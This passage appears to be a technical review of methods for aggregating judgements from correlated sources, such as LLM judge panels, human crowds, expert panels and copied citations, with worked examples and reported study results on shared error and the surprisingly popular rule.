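Zhao and colleagues prove that both versions can recover the hidden structure under certain conditions. For CARE-SVD, the hidden factors must be independent and differ in strength, and their patterns of influence on the judges must be orthogonal, as when each judge responds to only one factor. L then determines the patterns, except for their order and signs. Without such restrictions, many different sets of patterns produce the same L. Small departures from orthogonality cause small errors, but these grow as the factors become closer in strength. For CARE-Tensor, the three groups must be independent given Q and C, and the four components must be distinct. The proof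 also assumes, but doesn't show, that step 2 finds the correct groups. Under these conditions, the number of items needed grows only slightly faster than the number of judges.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets, using 11 to 20 small language models as judges and mostly human ratings as the standard. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, where it reduced the average error by 26.8%, from 0.851 points to 0.623. A simple average of the judges' scores had an error of 0.686, and CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than that.

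CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with two possible answers. On one dataset, where the task was to pick the better of two responses, the Dawid–Skene model was right 55.1% of the time, a majority vote 70.1% and CARE-Tensor 77.9%. Modelling the judges' error rates while ignoring their shared errors therefore reduced accuracy. But on another dataset CARE-SVD was right only 54.3% of the time, against 62.6% for the majority vote. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalties by performance on a validation set of 15% of the data, so the results benefited from some known answers.

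### Which factor is quality?

The factors can be separated mathematically, but the scores don't determine which one is quality, because swapping the labels Q and C leaves the probability of every score unchanged. CARE's default rule is to label the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality, on the reasoning that quality influences all judges while confounders are weaker or affect only some of them. If all the judges respond more to a confident tone than to accuracy, the strongest factor is tone, and CARE will rank answers by how confident they sound. The rule therefore assumes that shared error influences the judges less than the truth does, which is part of what the reader wanted to find out.

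The assumption that the strongest factor is the quality factor held on all six scoring datasets. Zhao and colleagues tested it by using each recovered factor in turn as the quality factor and comparing the results with the known ratings. They could do this only because they had the ratings.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated 36 judge features, of which 24 responded only to the confounder, nine only to quality and three to both. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor separated the dominant shared error from quality and remained accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct groups and used a small labelled sample to work out which components meant high quality.

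CARE works as intended when only a few judges share the bias. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined ten language models and two human raters with two simple programs, one that responded to an answer's length and one that responded to certain keywords. The strongest factor had a loading (a measure of how closely a judge follows it) of 0.80 for the model Mistral 7B, 0.34 for each human, and 0.10 and 0.04 for the programs. A second factor had a loading of 0.74 for the length program and 0.60 for one small language model, but less than 0.1 for the humans. The humans' loadings on the strongest factor may be lower only because their ratings were noisier. They could also be lower because that factor partly reflects a preference that the language models share and people don't, and we can't rule this out from the loadings.

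The paper offers two other ways to choose. One is to prefer a factor that influences all competent judges about equally. This would rule out the length factor here, but not a bias that every judge has. The other is to use a small set of answers that people have rated, which adds evidence from outside the judges' scores.

### Independence after conditioning on the text

Some shared errors have causes that the reader can observe. Suppose half of all texts are easy to classify and half are hard, every source is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, and the sources' errors are independent within each kind. Two sources are then both wrong on 0.25% of easy texts and 12.25% of hard ones, which averages to 6.25% of all texts. If their errors were independent across all texts, at the same average rate, the figure would be 4%. A reader who can tell which texts are hard can therefore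 apply the three-source calculation to each kind separately.

Egami and Shin build on this idea for social scientists who use language models to label documents and then study how the labels relate to other variables. Their method requires at least three imperfect labels per document. The labels must be independent given the true label and whatever else the researcher has recorded, such as the text's length, language and style, a numerical summary of its content, or the model's prompt.

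For each kind of text, the method estimates the probability that source j affirms a true claim, a_j, and a false one, b_j. It then replaces the source's report with

M_j = (X_j − b_j) / (a_j − b_j),

which averages 1 among true claims and 0 among false ones. If a source affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, for example, "yes" becomes 1.125 and "no" becomes −0.125. For three sources, the method puts the following quantity in place of the unknown truth:

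M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3 − 2M_1M_2M_3.

This combination also averages 1 or 0, and it is less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates. If such mistakes make each M_j average 1 + e among true claims, the combination averages 1 − 3e² − 2e³. An error of 0.1 in each M_j becomes an error of 0.032 in the combination.

In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, where the labels were conditionally independent by design, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value 94.8% of the time with three labels. Intervals based on a majority vote did so 1.8% of the time.

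Egami and Shin also tried the method on real labels, where nobody knew whether the assumption held. Using 1,412 online complaints from China, they estimated how an accusation of wrongdoing against local officials affects whether other officials report the complaint to their superiors. With expert labels for every complaint, the estimated effect was −1.04. Three language models used individually gave estimates from −1.87 to −0.39, and combining them with the new method gave −0.84. Across repeated samples, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert-based value 86% of the time, compared with between 15% and 57% for the single models. The shortfall from 95% is consistent with some remaining dependence, and two of the three models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, came from the same family.

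Conditioning on the text removes shared errors only if the recorded features capture their causes. It would not have corrected the chromosome count, because the length or difficulty of a 1950 paper would not have shown that 48 was wrong. The method must also determine which claims to label "true" and which "false" for every kind of text, for instance by assuming that one chosen source is always more likely to affirm true claims than false ones. If that assumption fails for some subject, the method reverses the labels there.

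### Counting groups instead of sources

Egami and Shin also describe a version of their method that allows any dependence within a group of sources, as long as there are at least three groups and the groups are independent of one another. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 could form one group, two Claude models another and an open-source model the third. Egami and Shin suggest adding human labellers, even if they are less accurate than the models, because people may make different mistakes.

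Suppose each of several groups has its own shared belief, and its members report that belief with independent noise. If the groups have enough members, the reader can recover each group's belief almost exactly and treat it as a single source. With only two groups, the ambiguity between two pairs of sources described above remains, even if each group has a thousand members. Three groups whose beliefs err independently are enough to resolve it, just as three independent sources are. If their beliefs have the same error rates as the sources in the original worked example, the reader still misjudges 7.1% of claims, however many members the groups have. Only adding more independent groups can reduce that figure.

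If two of the three groups share a mistake, they no longer count as separate views, so only two remain. The laboratories that counted 48 chromosomes with the old techniques would form one group, and Tjio and Levan's technique started a second. A reader could not have told from the reports alone which of the two was right.

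## How correlated are the errors of real sources?

Real sources often share so many errors that a large group provides only as much information as a few independent sources. Nine or ten language models judging the same items are typically equivalent to about two to four independent judges. Measured correlations between people's errors range from almost zero to 0.9 depending on the task, but there is less evidence for people than for models. All these figures depend on which answers the researchers treated as correct.

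### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. To find that number in a simple case, suppose n sources estimate the same quantities. Each source's errors have variance v, and the errors of two sources have an average correlation of ρ. The error of the sources' average then has variance

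v · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If the sources were independent, this would be v/n. The dependent sources are therefore as precise as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula is familiar from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers.

For example, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check product details, such as colour or material, against the text of online listings. It gave three different prompts to each of seven models, making 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their effective number is 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.8 here, so adding any number of similar judges would raise it by at most about 0.2.

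| Average correlation ρ | 3 sources | 9 sources | 21 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
| 0.36 | 1.74 | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

### What the formula leaves out

The effective number describes the precision of an average, but a panel's accuracy also depends on how good its members are. The 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but their majority matched the final labels on 95% of items, and an expert who reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts overturned none. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without expert review whenever the majority agreed with it.

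An average correlation also does not show which sources share errors. Suppose five of nine sources are exact copies, and the other four are independent of them and of each other. The average correlation is 0.28 and the effective number of sources is 2.8. But the five copies win every majority vote, so the vote is exactly as accurate as one of them alone. A reader who knew which sources were copies could count them as one and have five independent sources.

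Sources' errors can correlate even when the sources share no misconception. In the earlier example of easy and hard texts, the errors have a correlation of 0.14 over all the texts, only because everyone does worse on the hard ones. Conversely, correlation doesn't detect a shared error that is the same on every question. If everyone dates every historical event 20 years too late, correcting the dates doesn't change any of the correlations.

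### Crowds and expert panels

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events. Among people who received no special instructions, errors had an average correlation of 0.16. By the formula, 48 such people are equivalent to 5.6 independent ones, so averaging their answers should reduce the typical error to about 42% of one person's. The typical error did fall to 42%, from 186 years to 79.

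Forecasts of football matches gave a very different result. Keck and Tang asked 98 people for the probability of each possible outcome in 48 matches of the 2018 World Cup. Among those given no special instructions, the errors had a correlation of 0.90. At that correlation, a crowd of 31 is equivalent to 1.1 people with independent errors, and averaging reduced the error only from 17.8 to 15.7 percentage points. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the researchers measured error as distance from the bookmakers' odds. People who all depart from the odds in the same way could in principle be more accurate than the odds, but larger crowds also did little better when scored against the actual results.

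How people reach their answers affects how much error they share. Keck and Tang told some participants to reason carefully and others to answer quickly by intuition. The errors of one careful and one intuitive person had a correlation of −0.03 for the dates and 0.41 for the matches, lower than for two people given the same instructions.

Experts also share errors, although small test sets make this hard to measure. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels whose members had answered some questions with known answers. They recorded whether each expert's best estimate was above or below the true value. For eight experts in a European and American study of nuclear accidents, the average correlation was 0.55, making the panel equivalent to 1.6 independent experts. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of 23 questions, whereas fewer than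 one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. For five property investors forecasting office rents, the correlation was 0.32, making the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent experts.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence for only about half of the panels, and remark that this is weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But their test rejected independence for 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 test questions, and for only one of the 14 panels with fewer, so many of the remaining panels may have shared errors that the test was too weak to detect. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later analysed every study in the same Delft University database and found that where experts' errors were correlated, models that allowed for the correlation made better forecasts.

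### Copied mistakes

Identical misprints in citations also reveal copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, studied citations to 12 famous physics papers. One paper had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common appeared 78 times. Even if each citer who erred had a one in fifty chance of making that misprint, it should have appeared about four times.

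The researchers used a model of how misprints spread to estimate that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. Some repeated misprints have other explanations. For the paper with 196 misprints, 39 of the repeats came from papers that shared an author, and when the researchers checked 88 supposed misprints, 16 were errors in the citation database. These corrections are too small to remove the pattern. However, an author can copy a page number and still have read the paper, so the estimate measures only the copying of reference details, not of scientific claims.

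Websites copy factual data too. For *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues collected stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38. The sites gave conflicting values for 70% of items. Only 70% of the correct values had the support of most sites, and over 10% of the correct values weren't the most common value. Some sites shared data with one another, and this data was often of low quality. About half of the conflicts came from ambiguity, such as different definitions of the same quantity, and only about 30% seemed to be mistakes.

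These studies show that people and websites share errors, but they don't give a value of ρ for ordinary books, articles and web pages. The studies cover dates, football odds, office rents and page numbers, which differ too much from one another, and from most written claims, for any of the resulting figures to serve as a general estimate.

### Panels of language models

The measurements for language models are larger and easier to compare, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to every model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

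The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. The nine models' majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error rates on easier and harder items but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. When the nine real models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene algorithm was slightly less accurate than the majority, at 70.7%.

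Using models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44 and other pairs 0.39, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the effective number of independent judges was 3.5. The errors of three much stronger models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56. These models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

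| Panel | Test items | Average correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| The same nine (Kohli) | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
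| Six strong and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench v2 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number has the most accurate majority, so the effective number is a poor guide to which panel to trust. It is more useful for judging how strong the evidence is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each item once did not.

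Other studies also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlations among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

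Language models can share errors even with a different type of model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

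The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is the hardest to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study reported for people in crowds. However, Spiro measures error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which includes luck. If three forecasters all correctly give each toss in a series of coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, their errors by this measure are identical, so the correlation is 1 even though nobody has made a mistake.

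### Consistency and consensus

A model can also give consistent but wrong answers to variants of the same question. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four financial datasets, mostly professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as by paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. In most of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

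Although 60% of errors were this consistent, so were 89.7% of all answers. Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and inconsistent ones 33.7%, so consistency is useful evidence of correctness. But one model's consistency doesn't show whether different sources err together, so the researchers compared the two models on 4,264 shared items. Both gave consistent wrong answers on 159 of them, whereas about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess may come from questions that are hard for any model.

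Agreement between models can also reflect a standard that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
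|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but models agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depended on requirements raters could verify. These are correlations between scores, not errors, so they can't be used in the effective-number formula. On the more subjective criteria, there may also be no fact that makes the people right and the models wrong.

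### From model judges to human testimony

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, so a mistake that is common in the text could reappear in all of them. Spiro found some sign of this. On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and models leaned too far towards "yes" or "no" on much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. But that figure comes from only five data points, one for each subject area, and the match disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

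Models also make errors of their own. In Kohli's main test, about half of the mistakes on items that all nine models got wrong came from overusing the answer "contradiction". On RewardBench, all nine tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. These biases seem more likely to come from how developers train and prompt models than from false claims in books.

Training on many texts can make models' errors more correlated than their sources' errors, even if it adds no new shared error. In the earlier example where the sources' shared belief was wrong on 10% of claims, their errors have a correlation of 0.61. If models average over many such sources and reproduce the shared belief exactly, their errors have a correlation of 1, because averaging has removed the individual noise and left the 10% shared error. ρ measured on models therefore can't be applied to the people who wrote their training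 data.

Kohli compares models with people on the same items. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset, while labels from the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the human majority also defined the correct answers, so an error that most people made would count as correct. The comparison shows that models depart from the human majority together more than individual people do, but not how often the majority is wrong.

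### Whose answers count as correct?

Measuring all these error correlations required reference answers from outside the panel, because reports alone can't reveal an error that every source shares. In the example with a correlation of 0.61, a researcher who used the consensus of many sources as the reference would find a correlation of zero.

The reference answers may be wrong or debatable. Kohli acknowledges that where annotators were divided, the majority label may be a preference and not a correct answer. Li, Dong and colleagues took most of the stock values they treated as correct from a vote among five popular financial sites, which could share errors too. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, most judges gave lower ratings than people did, and the researchers note that unstated rating conventions could explain this.

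Wrong labels can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose several judges err independently on 5% of yes-or-no items, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. All the judges who answer a mislabelled item correctly then appear to make the same mistake, and the judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of their labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested only their ten open-weight judges, which are right just 63% of the time, and the effect is much greater for accurate judges. The correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok could arise without any shared mistakes if about 5% of the labels were wrong.

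Wrong labels would also make strong models appear to share errors with weak ones, but in the same study the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Label errors of 3 to 4% would be enough to produce that correlation, and would account for a correlation of at most about 0.4 among the three strong models. The rest of the strong models' correlation must have another cause, unless strong and weak models tend to make their real mistakes on different items.

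Errors also appear correlated when the labels are less debatable. Kohli's panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the exam questions in the financial study had professionally validated answers. Debatable labels therefore make the size of the correlation uncertain, but they don't fully account for it. They can also hide shared errors. If biologists in 1950 had supplied the reference answers, a panel of models that all gave the human chromosome number as 48 would have been marked correct.

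## Can other information in the text stand in for independence?

Other information in the text can only partly stand in for independence. What people say about other people's opinions can reveal that a majority is wrong, provided that some people hold better evidence. Contradictions can prove that two sources share errors, whether or not the sources are independent, but they give only a lower bound on the shared error. Neither kind of information can expose a mistake that every source makes and that fits with everything else the sources say.

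### Why votes and confidence are not enough

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the state's most famous city. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whether Philadelphia is the capital. Most wrongly said yes, and they were about as confident as those who said no, so giving more weight to confident answers did not correct the error. The majority was right that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

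Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always tell such cases apart, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. In their model, each respondent has one private piece of evidence and votes accordingly. Everyone knows how plausible each answer was beforehand and how people would vote if that answer were correct. Respondents use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to be and how others will vote. The table shows two questions of this kind.

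| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting "yes" if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting "yes" if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
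| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |

The correct answers differ even though the votes and confidence are identical. The general theorem applies to any number of possible answers. Given any votes and confidence, we can construct a world for each answer in which that answer is correct and ideal respondents would vote the same way with the same confidence.

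### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The predictions in the table do differ. People expected 81% to say that Philadelphia is the capital, but only 67% did, so "no" was more popular than predicted. For Columbia, "yes" was more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that receives more votes than people predict, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

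The proof for two possible answers starts from the fact that an answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the world where it is wrong, because the evidence for it is more common where it is correct. Respondents are unsure which world is real, so each predicts a weighted average of the votes in the two worlds. The actual vote for the correct answer is the higher of the two, so the average prediction falls below it unless everyone is certain.

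This works for a single question, whereas the Dawid–Skene model needs many claims to estimate each source's error rates. It also doesn't assume that most sources are right. But it still assumes that respondents' private evidence is independent given the correct answer, and that respondents share an accurate model of how people would vote if each possible answer were correct.

Some departures from this ideal do little harm. The rule still works if people predict the vote only for the world they consider more likely. If some people find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the result moves towards the majority vote.

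The surprisingly popular rule can also correct for information that everyone shares. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether various works would sell for more than $30,000. Everyone knew that most art is cheaper than that, so each vote counted the same background knowledge again. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional was right 30% of the time and the majority only 10%. The professionals' predictions of how others would vote reflected the same knowledge, so the rule needed only about 25% of votes to classify a work as expensive.

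### Results with people

Across 490 yes-or-no decisions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On the 290 items with confidence data, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The rule has done less well at predicting events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on sports and the 2018 US elections. They separately analysed the people who scored best on a quiz about football or politics, and recruited their basketball forecasters mainly from online forums for fans and gamblers. The last column shows the accuracy of FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting site.

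| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 elections | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 elections | Best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | Knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

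The rule beat the majority vote in all three knowledgeable groups, but by small margins. For football, the difference was 2.5 games out of 216, counting ties as half. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule did worse (71.8%) than the majority vote (77.3%). Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. In an earlier study of football predictions, the majority vote did better.

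### More than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues give a version for multiple-choice questions, but it requires, among other things, that people who vote for an answer think it more likely than anyone else does. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) credits Prelec and McCoy with extending the approach to any number of answers and kinds of evidence.

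Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) offer another general method in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*. They ask people for the probability of each answer, and ask at least some of them to predict the whole group's average probability. Each prediction should be an average of what the group would say in each possible world, weighted by the person's own probabilities. Predictions from as many people as there are answers therefore give enough equations to find the group's average in each world, if those people's beliefs vary enough.

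In the Philadelphia example, let m_yes be the average probability that people would give to "yes" if "yes" were correct, and m_no the average if "no" were correct. "Yes" voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3 and predict a group average of 0.595. "No" voters give it 1/6 and predict 0.524. Hence

(2/3) m_yes + (1/3) m_no = 0.595

(1/6) m_yes + (5/6) m_no = 0.524.

The solution is m_yes = 0.643 and m_no = 0.500. The actual average is 0.500, so the answer is "no". For Columbia the actual average is also 0.500, but the equations give m_yes = 0.500 and m_no = 0.250, so the answer is "yes".

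Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct answer in a large population if the group's average beliefs differ between worlds. People's predictions can be biased, as long as the average biases for any two worlds add up to less than the gap between the group's average beliefs in those worlds. In the Philadelphia example the gap is 0.143, so the predictions could be off by seven percentage points in each world.

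The theorem allows some dependence between people, but each person's evidence must be nearly independent of almost everyone else's once the correct answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues warn that this would be a poor assumption if everyone got political information from the same few unreliable news outlets.

In a test of the method, 199 people assigned 20 digital artworks to four price ranges. The method's answers were off by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for the range that people considered most likely. But it chose the correct range for only five of the 20 works, the same as the average for random guessing.

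### Does ordinary text contain the predictions?

In all these studies, researchers asked people directly for their predictions. Ordinary text contains looser statements about other people's opinions, such as "most people think" or "contrary to popular belief". These rarely give a percentage or specify the people they refer to. Writers may also be more likely to mention a common opinion when they disagree with it. No one appears to have tested how often such statements would be good enough for the method.

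Even with good predictions, the share of texts that give an answer may not reflect the share of people who believe it. In the Philadelphia example, suppose that people who say "yes" write about the question more than 2.5 times as often as people who say "no". More than five sixths of the texts then contain the answer "yes", which is more than the average prediction in those texts. The rule therefore chooses the wrong answer, although every prediction is ideal.

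A language model's forecast of what people say can't replace these predictions, because a perfect forecast would equal the actual share of each answer, and no answer would be more popular than predicted. The method works because respondents with different evidence don't know how everyone else will answer.

Language models can also serve as the respondents. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models to answer yes-or-no questions and to estimate what percentage of language models would answer "yes". They sampled 25 answers from each model. On 100 factual questions from the BoolQ dataset, the surprisingly popular rule changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.2 percentage points compared with a majority vote of the same model's answers. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the change ranged from −2.3 to +5.2 points.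 They report that when all five models were pooled on the expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But they also report, in an appendix, that the rule produced large gains on those questions, so this result is hard to interpret.

The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying which answers were correct. This helps the method only if a minority of models answer correctly and predict that the others will be wrong, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that such minorities are rare in groups of language models.

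Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, also found no gain in accuracy. When four language models judged 871 code-review items, the surprisingly popular rule and several related scoring methods were each about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The related methods did reduce calibration error by 21 to 32%. Liu attributes the loss of accuracy partly to the models' shared training data, which makes their answers dependent.

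### When nobody holds the minority evidence

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can give only the best answer in light of the evidence people have, which may be misleading. By the earlier argument about shared error, adding people's statements about one another's opinions cannot help to identify the truth if those statements, like their reports, depend on it only through a shared belief. At best, the statements let the reader recover the shared belief for every claim, including those on which it is wrong.

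Suppose that 98% of cytologists in 1950 would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes. The rule would have rejected 48 if they had predicted, on average, that 99% would give that answer, and accepted it if they had predicted 97%. Unless some of them had evidence for another number, the difference between those predictions would have had nothing to do with how many chromosomes humans have.

Some people did have such evidence. The group that repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in liver cells still believed the number was 48, so they would presumably have voted with the majority. A survey might have revealed what they had seen by asking whether there was at least a 5% chance that 48 was wrong. The theorem for two answers also covers such questions, because it holds even if people vote "yes" whenever the probability exceeds some threshold other than one half. But ordinary text rarely contains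 answers to such questions unless someone has asked them.

### Contradictions that two readers share

Contradictions are evidence of error even when nobody knows which claims are true. If someone accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, at least one of these judgements is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such pairs to measure errors that two readers share. A reader here is either a language model's yes-or-no answer or a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal activations.

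Each pair contains exactly one true claim and one false one. A reader can accept the false claim in two ways. In a double acceptance, A, the reader accepts both claims. In a flip, F, the reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The share of pairs in which both readers accept the false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call the false-agreement rate, is therefore

FA = P(A_1, A_2) + P(A_1, F_2) + P(F_1, A_2) + P(F_1, F_2).

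The first term is the consistency floor. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which claims are true, because two readers who both accept both claims in a pair must share an error. Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10%, but the contradictions establish only 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one reader has flipped, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, and the answers could equally well be agreement on a true claim.

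Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower bound the readers' answers can provide without further assumptions. The lowest upper bound is the share of pairs in which both readers accept the same claim, whether or not they also accept the other one. If the readers in the example accept a common claim in 90 pairs, the false-agreement rate could be anything from 6% to 90%. Both limits are possible because the answers are consistent with either claim in each pair being true. Switching which claim is true can also turn agreement on a true claim into a shared flip, so the rate of shared flips is not identifiable.

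### How much shared error the floor certifies

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Four of their five datasets had suitable pairs of claims. The table shows the share of false agreement that the floor certified. The researchers could calculate this share because they had the correct answers.

| Readers | Short factual statements | Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Whether one text implies another (RTE) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
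|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Models' answers, adjusted for a bias towards "yes" | 78% | 36% | 32% | 37% |
| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

The floor accounted for most of the errors in the models' unadjusted answers because the models said "yes" too often and so contradicted themselves. After the adjustment, on the three datasets other than the short statements, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the floor was between 2% and 11%. These are medians over pairs of models.

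The floor is low, but it doesn't require independence. For comparison, the researchers estimated each reader's error rate with the Dawid–Skene model and took the lower of two readers' rates as an upper limit on their false agreement. For the models' answers about film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded this supposed limit in 51 of 78 pairs of models.

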